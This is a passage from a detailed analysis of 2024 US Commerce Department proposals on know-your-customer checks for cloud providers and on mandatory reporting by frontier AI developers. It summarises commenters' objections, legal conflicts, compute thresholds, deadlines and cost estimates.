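The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that an American driver's license does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, because foreigners can get one too. To show that they were not foreign, customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. The draft did not say what evidence would be enough, so a provider that feared penalties would probably ask for these documents and keep copies. The center saw a particular danger for journalists and dissidents. It asked BIS to list acceptable evidence and to require providers to destroy it promptly after verifying that a customer was American.

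BIS could easily have made those changes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition went further and argued that the checks exceeded the authority granted by IEEPA, which covers only transactions with a foreign interest. The government could reply that a rule about foreign customers can't work if providers can't check which customers are foreign, and that the program would no longer apply to customers verified as American. The coalition's argument is stronger the more information American customers have to provide.

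The coalition proposed that providers treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address, or certified that they were American. It also proposed exempting accounts sold on a mass-market basis to individuals and small businesses. These changes would have spared most Americans any inconvenience, but the Institute for Security and Technology expected hackers to disguise themselves with American internet addresses. BIS could not have fully satisfied both the privacy objection and the evasion objection, because lighter checks on Americans make it easier to pose as an American.

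The Center for Democracy & Technology saw a similar problem in the two-year retention of foreign customers' records. It argued that this would make providers attractive targets for hackers and conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights coalition, added in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would demand the stored data and that civil society groups abroad could suffer.

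### Which services, and at what cost

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that BIS had gone beyond its own definition of cloud infrastructure by including services such as content delivery networks and proxies, and feared that the same loose reading could extend to blogs and family photo storage. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued in February 2022 for a broad reading that covered all domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. BIS could have settled the question of scope with a tighter definition. The coalition also argued that IEEPA forbids regulating the cross-border transmission of information, even indirectly. That may be a good objection to checks on proxy services, but it is a weak one to a rule about renting chips.

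The coalition thought BIS's cost estimate was far too low. BIS had assumed 20 minutes and $39 per customer, while a 2022 survey of global banks found that a customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. However, banks are a poor guide to what cloud providers would spend. Nearly all the surveyed banks had at least 500 people on this work, and most completed no more than 4,000 reviews a month, or at most eight per employee. That slow pace suggests the reviews covered complicated corporate clients rather than people opening a hosting account.

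One member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million to set up a program. If each of the 1,837 firms in BIS's high estimate spent $1 million, the cost, spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, would be about $260 million a year, which exceeds BIS's high estimate of $171.7 million for the whole rule.

SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, estimated that customer checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It multiplied the cloud infrastructure industry's $48.6 billion in revenue by about 5.2 percent, the share of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019. It did not explain why cloud companies would spend the same share. The Chamber told Commerce not to compare cloud companies with banks, but used the size of banks' compliance teams to argue that the checks would be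 expensive.

Foreign rivals would not have faced these costs. BSA objected that customers would have to wait for verification before using an American service but could start using a foreign one immediately. Voci was more worried about European politics. The European Commission had approved a new framework for transferring personal data to the United States in July 2023, after the EU's top court struck down the previous one. European officials were also drafting a cloud certification scheme, and some versions would have required foreign companies to keep data in Europe. The Chamber feared that a new American demand for customer data would strengthen the case for such limits. It gave no estimate of lost sales, but the worry was reasonable because no ally had announced similar checks.

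SIIA predicted that hackers would easily beat the checks with false identities, but also that the checks would almost certainly drive them to foreign providers. Few hackers would have reason to switch if the checks were always that easy to beat.

### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection came from Richard Salgado, a former federal prosecutor who later directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. Six days before the deadline, they argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024) that a 1986 statute forbids the AI training reports.

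The Stored Communications Act bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government information about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It has narrow exceptions, such as the customer's consent or an imminent danger to life. BIS's definition of cloud infrastructure, which includes "processing" and "storage", covers nearly the same services as the Act. The draft would have required companies selling those services to report a foreign customer's name, address and means of payment to Commerce without legal process.

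A regulation cannot override a statute, so Commerce would have needed another statute to override the 1986 Act, and IEEPA was the only candidate. Salgado and Litt argued that IEEPA could not do this because it is a general law from the 1970s, while the 1986 Act is later and deals specifically with customer records. Courts ordinarily let the specific law prevail. Congress could have written an exception for national emergencies declared by a President, but did not. BIS's proposal did not mention the conflict.

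The Center for Democracy & Technology adopted the argument but noted that the Act blocks only the automatic reports. Commerce could still require providers to keep records, which investigators could then obtain with a subpoena. BSA added that investigators might need more than a subpoena to get the details of a training run. The objection to automatic reports also seems to apply to the annual list of foreign resellers, since a reseller is itself a provider's customer.

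The Act ruled out the draft as written, but BIS had at least two other ways to get reports on foreign training runs. It could have required providers to obtain each foreign customer's consent to reporting as a condition of service, although a court might not accept consent that the government had in effect compelled. BSA proposed a safer route, in which foreign customers would report their own computing use to the American government and the provider would only check that they had done so. Commerce would then have relied on customers' honesty, with the provider's refusal of service as the main sanction.

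### An AI model nobody had defined

Commenters of every kind objected that they could not tell which AI models the reporting duty covered. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that existing models, large and small, could already help write attack software, and that almost any text generator could produce disinformation. SIIA pointed out that the draft covered use that "could result" in training a covered model, a phrase that could describe nearly any purchase of computing power. It also feared that "training" included fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

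These fears were overstated while Biden's interim thresholds applied. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce could not lawfully set the later conditions in interpretive rules, because nobody could derive a specific number of operations from a phrase as vague as "potential capabilities". A rule that creates a new duty needs public comment. The objection was strong, but Commerce could resolve it simply by proposing the number and taking comments on it.

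Providers also said they had no access to a customer's training methods or security record, so Voci proposed a test based only on what providers can see. A foreign customer's run would count if it used a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on advanced chips already under export control, within a limited time, such as three months. The time limit was meant to exclude customers who pass 10^26 operations gradually through other work.

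A customer using chips that can do 10^15 operations per second, running at a third of that speed, would need about 39,000 of them to finish such a run in three months. Biden's interim test would have covered only clusters of at least 100,000 such chips, so the Chamber's version would have covered some runs that the interim test did not. The Chamber's version also had a large loophole, because a developer with 30,000 chips would take 116 days and never have to report. BIS could have narrowed the loophole with a longer period.

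### Changes to the text

Commenters also proposed many smaller amendments, most of which BIS could have adopted without changing the design.

| Part of the draft | Requested change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention of records | At most 90 days (BSA) | An attack discovered later would leave investigators without records |
| Verification before access | Let customers start while checks continue (BSA) | A hacker may need the server only briefly |
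| Exemption for abuse monitoring | Deadlines, written reasons and appeals (Voci); minimum standards (Institute for Security and Technology) | Little, beyond the work of writing standards |
| AI reports on all foreign customers | Only customers from countries of concern (Voci; CCIA) | Customers could use front companies elsewhere |
| Criminal penalties | Remove them (BSA) | IEEPA itself makes willful violations a crime, so BIS could not remove them all |

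BSA, SIIA, the Chamber and the joint letter's signatories also asked BIS to split the proposal in two. BIS could then have added a numerical threshold to the AI part, which had the worst legal problems, and sought comment on it again while finishing the rest. This would not have satisfied the Chamber, which opposed the identity checks themselves. On the day comments closed, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, still expected final rules before the end of the year.

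## The mandatory survey of AI developers, January to September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Commerce never announced which companies these were, how many there were, how many answered, or what officials concluded from the answers, and its announcements did not include the questionnaire. Almost everything known about the survey comes from a few sentences in official statements over the next nine months, and those sentences are not entirely consistent.

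### A survey that sounded like a rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on the day BIS sent the survey. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) confirms the date. According to the press article *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said the department was using the Defense Production Act "to do a survey" under which companies would report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say when the requirement would begin. The article reported that a rule could take effect the following week, but BIS had not proposed one.

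Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day tasks. It stated that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" and must also report large computing clusters, but it did not mention a survey. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, lawyers following the subject could not tell which legal instrument the administration had used until BIS described the survey in its September proposal.

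BIS's later account in the Federal Register suggests that each company answered the survey once, although Raimondo and the White House both made the requirement sound continuous. Under the September proposal, companies that had completed the survey would have had to report any additions or changes "since the survey". BIS would have had little need to ask for these if companies were already sending them, though the questionnaire may have asked for some updates.

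### Why BIS did not need a new rule

BIS already had regulations for using its section 705 power to demand answers, in Part 702 of the Commerce Department's trade regulations, "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections". They let BIS enforce a survey by subpoena, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, and section 702.3 protects the confidentiality of what companies submit.

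BIS also had to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Under that law, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a federal request for information unless the request carries a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Getting a new number takes time, but BIS already had one, 0694-0119, for surveys of industries that matter to national security. Most of these surveys ask about employment, finances, supply chains and research, and some add a few unusual questions for a particular industry. BIS wrote in September that it would use this number for the quarterly AI reports. It did not state which number the January survey carried, but it ordinarily used this one for such work.

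An AI survey about dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights was far from BIS's usual subjects, but the bureau had a lot of experience with the basic method. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, Rozman-Kendler (2024), the BIS official in charge of export administration, told a House subcommittee on 8 May that Commerce had carried out more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys in 38 years, on subjects from semiconductors to footwear. In May the department was also asking companies about space suppliers, public health products and Chinese-made chips.

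### Who received it and what they told the government

BIS described the recipients in September as companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Rozman-Kendler described the project as a survey of "frontier" AI developers and "computing cluster providers". These groups overlap, since companies such as Google and Microsoft both build models and own data centers. But a company that only rents out chips belongs only to the second group, and the official statements do not make clear whether BIS surveyed any such company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reported in September that Commerce had collected initial responses from major developers and providers of computing power.

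Press reports named OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies that the requirement would affect. In July 2024, Holmes filed a public-records request, *AI disclosures* (2024), for the submissions of those three companies and of Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The names were reasonable guesses by outsiders, and Commerce confirmed none of them.

Rozman-Kendler testified that BIS had asked developers in the survey how they were building advanced models and how they kept them safe and secure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), issued around the end of October, states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. Paragraph 4.2(a) of Biden's order lists these subjects alongside the ownership and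 protection of model weights, so BIS probably asked about weights too.

The statement about red-team results is puzzling because few if any companies could have had a finished model above the 10^26 threshold to test when they received the survey. Even in September, BIS thought that almost no model in use exceeded it. The companies may have reported tests on smaller models, or on models still in training, but Commerce did not explain. Officials would have learned little about what was coming from tests on a model already on sale, while results from an unfinished one would have given them the early warning that Raimondo had described.

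BIS came closest to publishing a result when it estimated in September that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the estimate vague to protect its respondents. Its information may also have been incomplete, especially on clusters, because a company could own one without developing models.

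Officials never said what they had learned, partly because of Section 705's confidentiality rule. Commerce's standards institute replied to Holmes's records request, but the public correspondence contains no company's submission. BIS could still have published general findings, as it did in 2010, when its survey-based assessment of counterfeit electronics led to Senate hearings and changes in the law on military purchasing. But with perhaps a dozen AI companies answering, even an average could have revealed one company's secrets.

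The survey may also have been too recent for a report. Congress told Commerce to survey the microelectronics industry in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and Commerce delivered its first assessment in December 2023. In May 2024 Rozman-Kendler still listed the AI survey among the department's unfinished projects. By September the law firm Paul, Weiss referred to the AI survey's "conclusion", although BIS published no closing date.

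### Safety test or industrial study

Officials gave different reasons for collecting the information. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by SecurityWeek that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Rozman-Kendler told Congress that the answers would help the government develop safety and security standards, which would make Americans and their government more comfortable using AI. In its September proposal, BIS put the needs of military suppliers first.

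Buchanan's reason fits the survey poorly. A company met its obligation by answering every question truthfully, even if it described a dangerous model. BIS could not use the survey to delay a model's release or order changes to it. The safety of a public chatbot is also, at best, only part of what section 705's industry studies are meant to assess.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, pressed Raimondo on this at a budget hearing in June 2024. He argued that Congress had meant the Act for wartime procurement and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones now mattered to defense just as tanks and missiles did. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a critical account by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, objected that the Act exists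 to increase production of scarce defense goods, and that AI was not scarce.

The shortage argument is weak against a survey, because industry studies under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act do not depend on a shortage, and Commerce had been carrying them out for decades. Critics would have had a stronger objection to using the Act as a general safety law for AI, but officials invited that objection mainly by what they said about the survey. The questions themselves, about which models companies are building and how well they protect them, are close to what BIS asks other industries.

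### The biological survey

In its September proposal, BIS wrote that a "separate survey" would cover models trained primarily on biological sequence data, for which Biden's order had set the lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The future tense suggests that BIS had not yet sent that survey, eight months after the first one. Rozman-Kendler had listed only one AI survey in May. The department's anniversary statement in the autumn did not mention a biological survey either, only a voluntary request for information on AI models for chemistry and biology from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce body that tests advanced models.

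No official statement from 2024 mentions BIS sending the biological survey, and it probably never did. The promise of a second survey suggests that the January questionnaire left out biological models. If so, their developers had no reporting duty under the order. The White House had nevertheless declared the 90-day tasks complete in January.

The delay may have had a practical cause. Developers of very large general models are fairly easy to find because so few organizations can afford to train them. But a hundred chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at a third of that speed, would complete a 10^23-operation run in about five weeks. A university laboratory or a small biotechnology company could manage that, so BIS would have had to search a much larger and less familiar group for survey recipients. BIS also argued that the September proposal would not burden small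 organizations because crossing its thresholds took so much computing power, a claim it could not easily have made about biological models.

### What a standing rule would add

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release on the September proposal. The proposal would add a periodic reporting duty to BIS's existing survey regulations, as Skadden noted in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

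| | The 2024 survey | The standing rule proposed in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that BIS identified and sent the questionnaire | Any American company, or person in the United States, that crosses a threshold or plans to |
| How often | Apparently once | Every quarter |
| Future activity | Training plans, over a period BIS did not disclose | Plans for the next six months |
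| Questions | BIS chooses them | BIS chooses them after each notification, but must cover the topics in the rule |
| Steps before it binds anyone | BIS sends it | Public comment and White House review |
| How it ends | BIS sends no more questionnaires | BIS repeals the rule, normally after another round of comment |

The first row matters most for companies that the government does not know about. A developer that never received the questionnaire had no duty to answer it, however large its model. The standing rule would have required the same developer to report, though BIS might not have noticed a violation. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for a registry of large collections of advanced chips so that BIS could see who had the hardware. BIS could also have used the registry to choose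 survey recipients.

The survey and the proposed rule also differ greatly in timing. Suppose a developer answered the survey in March 2024 and decided in June to train a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting in August. Unless the questionnaire asked for updates, the developer would not have had to report anything more to BIS. If the proposed rule had been in force, the developer would have had to notify BIS by 15 July and then answer detailed questions within 30 days of receiving them.

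The survey covered companies' plans for training runs as well as their finished models. Such plans go out of date quickly because companies buy more chips, abandon runs and change the size of models, so a list drawn up in early 2024 would have been a poor guide by the end of that year.

BIS could have repeated the survey every quarter without writing a regulation. That would have kept the information from known developers up to date, but officials would have had to decide to send it each time, and their successors could have ended it by doing nothing. BIS also had experience collecting information under a standing regulation, which is more durable. Under another part of the Defense Production Act, it uses one to collect yearly data from defense exporters on "offsets", the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. By May 2024, it had sent Congress 28 annual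 reports on offsets.

### The case for a survey first

The strongest argument for starting with a survey is that it was faster than writing a rule. The proposed reporting rule did not appear until more than ten months after Biden's order, and a government worried about the next generation of models would have had good reason not to wait that long.

The requirement drew some early support outside government. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called it proportionate, given that companies were spending billions on training and their own leaders were warning of superintelligence. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a model can be dangerous without crossing a computing threshold, which is a problem for both a survey and a standing rule.

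A survey also lets an agency find out which questions companies can answer before it writes those questions into law. BIS called its survey a "pilot", which implies this purpose, but the September proposal shows little evidence of it. BIS kept the order's computing thresholds for general models and clusters, raised the threshold for the speed of links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and repeated the order's reporting topics almost word for word. It may have learned from the answers that a short notification followed by tailored questions would work better than one long form, but it did not attribute any of its choices to the survey.

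BIS also asked the public in September how it should collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive". By then it had held the developers' answers to the first survey for months.

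## The AI reporting proposal, September to October 2024

BIS published its reporting proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October, the 30 days that the Defense Production Act requires. The existing regulations on BIS's industry surveys had no automatic reporting duty, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to them, requiring companies to report without being asked.

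Under the proposal, anyone doing or planning AI work above a certain size would email BIS a notification every quarter. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS wrote the size thresholds into the draft but left the exact questions for later.

### What would have triggered a report

The draft in the Federal Register defines two "applicable activities", either of which would trigger reporting. The first is a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second is "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster that can in theory do more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

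Biden's order had set the link speed threshold at 100 gigabits per second, and BIS did not explain why it raised the figure. Large clusters of the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, commonly used 400-gigabit links, so the higher threshold probably still covered them while excluding slower clusters. BIS also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Two neighboring buildings joined by fast links might therefore have counted as one reportable cluster under the draft and as two clusters too small to report under the order. However, the draft describes the links as "data center networking", and it is unclear whether a cable between two sites would qualify.

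The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. BIS noted that "company" could include universities and research centers. The duty covered American subsidiaries of foreign firms, but apparently not subsidiaries that American firms had set up under foreign law. Read literally, the definition also covered an American engineer at a foreign laboratory, though BIS surely did not expect engineers to report their employers' training runs.

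A developer who rented computing power would have reported the training run, and the cloud company would have reported the cluster. But a foreign developer would have had no duty to report, and the cloud company would not have had to report the run because it was not conducting it. BIS would have learned of such a run automatically only if the cloud proposal had also taken effect.

BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. It did not say whether successive stages count as one run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but together they do. In its October comments, CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that did not count.

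### The thresholds in chips

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The number of chips in such a cluster depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) used for each value. Shorter values are less exact but faster to process. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit values and twice as many on 8-bit values, so the cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,000 at 8 bits.

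BIS did not specify a precision. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the higher speed, at which a smaller cluster would meet the threshold, but "for AI training" suggests the precision developers actually trained with, which was mostly 16 bits. BIS could have used total processing performance, the measure in its export controls, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the values and so gives an H100 the same score at either precision.

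The draft does specify counting speed "without sparsity". This excludes the higher speed that chip makers also advertise, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Using that speed would have doubled the H100's figure again and lowered the threshold to about 25,000 chips at 8 bits.

Numerical precision doesn't affect the threshold for training runs, because a multiplication counts as one operation however many bits the numbers have. A developer can cross that threshold on a much smaller cluster by training for longer.

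### The quarterly cycle

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of activities planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 calendar days after the company receives them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete notification or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS points out the gap |
| Answers to follow-up questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
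| Affirmation of no applicable activities | Each of the seven quarters after the one covered by the last notification |

BIS gave itself no deadline for sending its questions. A notification due on 15 April would list everything planned up to 15 October. Because each notification would cover the next two quarters, a developer who planned a run well in advance would report it twice before it started, which would give BIS a chance to notice changes.

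The questions had to cover four topics. Three came from Biden's order: training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth and broadest was any other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. BIS's preamble attributes this topic to the order as well, but the order doesn't contain it. The list was only a minimum, since the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that BIS would gain "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities".

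### One company's reporting year

Suppose the rule takes effect unchanged on 1 January 2025. An American developer has 60,000 H100s and decides in March to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 September. If the cluster runs at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, training takes about 116 days. The dates of BIS's actions are hypothetical, and the other dates follow from the proposed rule.

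| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of the planned run |
| 25 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 25 May | The company's answers are due |
| 2 June | BIS finds the section on protecting the weights incomplete |
| 16 June | The corrected answers are due |
| 20 June | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 27 June | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The company notifies BIS of the run again, and BIS can send new questions |
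| 1 September | Training starts |
| 15 October | The company notifies BIS that the run is under way |
| 26 December | Training ends |
| 15 January 2026 | The company reports on the quarter in which the run ended |

BIS learns of the run four and a half months before it starts, far earlier than under the cloud proposal. The test results come later, because the company can't test a finished model before the end of December. If BIS sends questions on 25 January, the answers are due on 24 February, and the company may have released the model by then. If the company plans no more large runs, it then files seven affirmations of inactivity, the last on 15 October 2027.

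The company also has to decide whether to report its cluster of 60,000 H100s. The cluster can perform 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is well below the threshold, but 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is above it. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to report it.

If the company decides on 20 April to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and starts on 1 May, the 64-day run ends on 4 July. BIS first hears of the run on 15 July, after the model is complete, even though the company has met every deadline.

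### Loose ends in the draft

The notification requirement and the follow-up questions cover different models. A company would have to notify BIS of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even one that only predicts the weather. But most of the questions concern dual-use foundation models, so a company with only a weather model would mainly have answered that it had none. BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model has no computing threshold, so once a large training run or cluster had triggered the process, BIS could also have asked about the company's smaller models. The preamble describes the requirements more narrowly, as meant for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions.

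BIS was also inconsistent about who must affirm that they have nothing to report. The proposed text requires this only of those who have filed a notification within the last seven quarters. In one part of the preamble, however, BIS wrote that covered persons with no applicable activities would have to affirm that fact each quarter. Read literally, this would require every American citizen to email BIS four times a year, because the definition of "covered U.S. person" includes all citizens. Elsewhere in the preamble, a company that no longer meets the thresholds affirms for seven quarters that nothing in its last report has changed, which is different from affirming that it has no applicable activities.

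The draft was also unclear about existing clusters. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the draft covered "coming into possession" of one, so a company that had bought 100,000 chips in 2023 could argue that it had nothing to report when the rule took effect. The draft didn't make clear whether a company had to report the same cluster again every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the software association SIIA (2024) asked BIS to clarify this, and CCIA wanted owners to be able to simply affirm that the cluster was still operating. BIS promised a simple notification of that kind in the preamble but didn't include it in the proposed text.

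None of the four question topics mentioned clusters, although the order required owners to report them. A firm that only rents out chips could have received questions about models it doesn't have. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. BIS could have asked about these things anyway, but with an explicit topic, owners would have known what to expect.

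BIS also defined "knowledge" by reference to the export-control rules but never used the word in the duties. The definition may be left over from an earlier version. None of these problems would have been hard to fix in a final rule.

### How often to report, and what it would cost

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. With fewer companies, each would have a larger share, such as 1,000 hours each for five companies. The 333-hour figure is therefore closer to a minimum, though the Chamber called it the maximum that BIS expected any company to spend.

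The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all said their members expected to spend much more time than BIS had estimated. The Chamber said a single report would need contributions from lawyers and from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, develop the models, test them and forecast customer demand. Their claim is plausible, but the associations gave no estimates of their own.

Even a large error in the 5,000-hour estimate would make little difference to companies of this size. At $157 an hour, the rate BIS used for lawyers in the cloud proposal, 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $785,000 a year. If the true figure were ten times higher, each of 15 companies would pay about $520,000 a year. A company with 100,000 H100s has spent billions of dollars on the chips alone. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with BIS in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development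 of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the cost was minimal next to the cost of training large models.

SIIA worried about the proposal's effect on start-ups. The thresholds would have exempted nearly all of them, but a well-funded start-up renting tens of thousands of chips would have needed staff to answer the department's questions.

The associations wanted fewer reports. SIIA and CCIA asked for one or two a year, and the Chamber asked for one. CCIA argued that BIS would struggle to review so much information every quarter, and also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. According to Bullock's summary of the developers' comments, Anthropic asked for two reports a year and more time to answer questions.

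With a six-month look-ahead, two reports a year would just cover the whole year, as long as companies knew their plans six months in advance. One report a year would leave half the year uncovered. A company reporting on 15 January would list its plans up to 15 July, and BIS would not learn of a run that started in August until the following January. A 12-month look-ahead would have closed this gap, but the Chamber did not propose one.

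Safety researchers had the opposite worry, that quarterly reports would miss sudden changes. MIRI wanted companies to notify BIS promptly after deciding on an unplanned large run, for example within one business week. It warned that a developer might otherwise start a risky run just after filing a report. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked for notice within five days of any major improvement in capabilities with imminent implications for national defense. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute's comment (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed one week for capabilities that the developer had not expected.

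BIS could have reconciled these demands by requiring two full reports a year, plus a short notice whenever a company decided on a run that its last report had not mentioned. Companies would have had less paperwork, and BIS would have heard about the May run in the example before it ended. A duty to report "major" improvements would have been harder to apply, because developers would have had to judge which improvements were major.

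### Keeping the answers safe

Under the draft, companies would send notifications to an ordinary government email address. Those emails would have shown which companies planned to train the largest models, and when. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help once an intruder can read the inbox. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked BIS in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) to publish an encryption key so that only BIS staff could read the messages. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. Nobody defended email, and BIS could easily have replaced it. BIS had left open how companies would submit their detailed answers.

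The associations also wanted BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705, so stating the exemption would mainly have reassured companies.

Some commenters thought too much secrecy would make the reports less useful. MIRI suggested three tiers, with the strongest protection for the most sensitive details, such as new training methods. BIS would share results of dangerous-capability tests with specific agencies, including the AI Safety Institute. The policy institute IAPS went further in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposing that BIS could become a clearing house, sorting reports and passing the urgent ones to the right agencies. The draft did not explain which other agencies would see the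 answers, which was a serious gap because BIS had little experience with biological weapons or with software attacks by AI models.

### What to ask, and whom

Biden's order and the draft's preamble both list the dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, whose test results companies should report. The proposed text refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing", so METR asked BIS to add the list. METR also noted that the draft would have companies describe measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests. It suggested the word "safety" instead, because better performance on a test of how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon means a more dangerous model.

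METR listed benchmarks that BIS could ask about and recommended also asking for studies that compare how well people do on dangerous planning tasks with and without a model's help. Such comparisons come closer to measuring real danger than a model's score on a multiple-choice exam, but BIS could only ask for results that existed.

Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-team exercises, including odd results that companies sometimes discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers and their financial ties to the developer. This would have let BIS check a company's conclusions itself, but only if it had staff who could interpret the data. Palisade Research asked for a short summary form that non-experts could follow, which would have been more useful to most officials.

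SIIA's comments are a rare clue to what the January questionnaire contained, which SIIA had presumably learned from companies that answered it. The association asked BIS to move away from the idea of a "pause" in development, to stop overstating outside testers' role in companies' decisions, and to keep revising the general performance benchmarks it collected. It also wanted more room for open-ended answers, partly because developers often build safeguards into the product around a model instead of the model itself.

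The proposed rule depended on companies reporting truthfully. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS each proposed a channel for employees to contact BIS directly, and IAPS would have opened it to outsiders as well. Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter. BIS could have used its inspection powers under section 705 to check companies' answers, but the draft included no routine checks.

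### Whether computing power is the right test

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported collecting the information but objected to the reporting trigger. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), it argued that a large model can be harmless while a smaller one is dangerous, and that BIS should use performance thresholds. It pointed out that draft guidance from Commerce's own AI Safety Institute already assessed models by their capabilities.

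A performance threshold wouldn't work for BIS, though, because the draft asked companies for their plans, and nobody can measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. A developer does know roughly how much computing power a training run will use, because it has to reserve the chips. MIRI accepted that computing power was an imperfect measure but called it the best one available.

MIRI was more concerned that the threshold would go out of date. It cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the operations, about 1.25 × 10^25, and stay below the threshold. Developers were also learning to improve finished models by letting them compute longer when answering, as OpenAI had shown with its o1 model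 in September 2024.

BIS wrote the number into the regulation, so changing it would normally have required another round of comment. That made it harder to update than under the cloud proposal, but it let companies see exactly what they were commenting on.

CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to adopt the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, so that all companies would measure their training runs the same way. The request seems sensible, since the draft had almost no instructions on counting.

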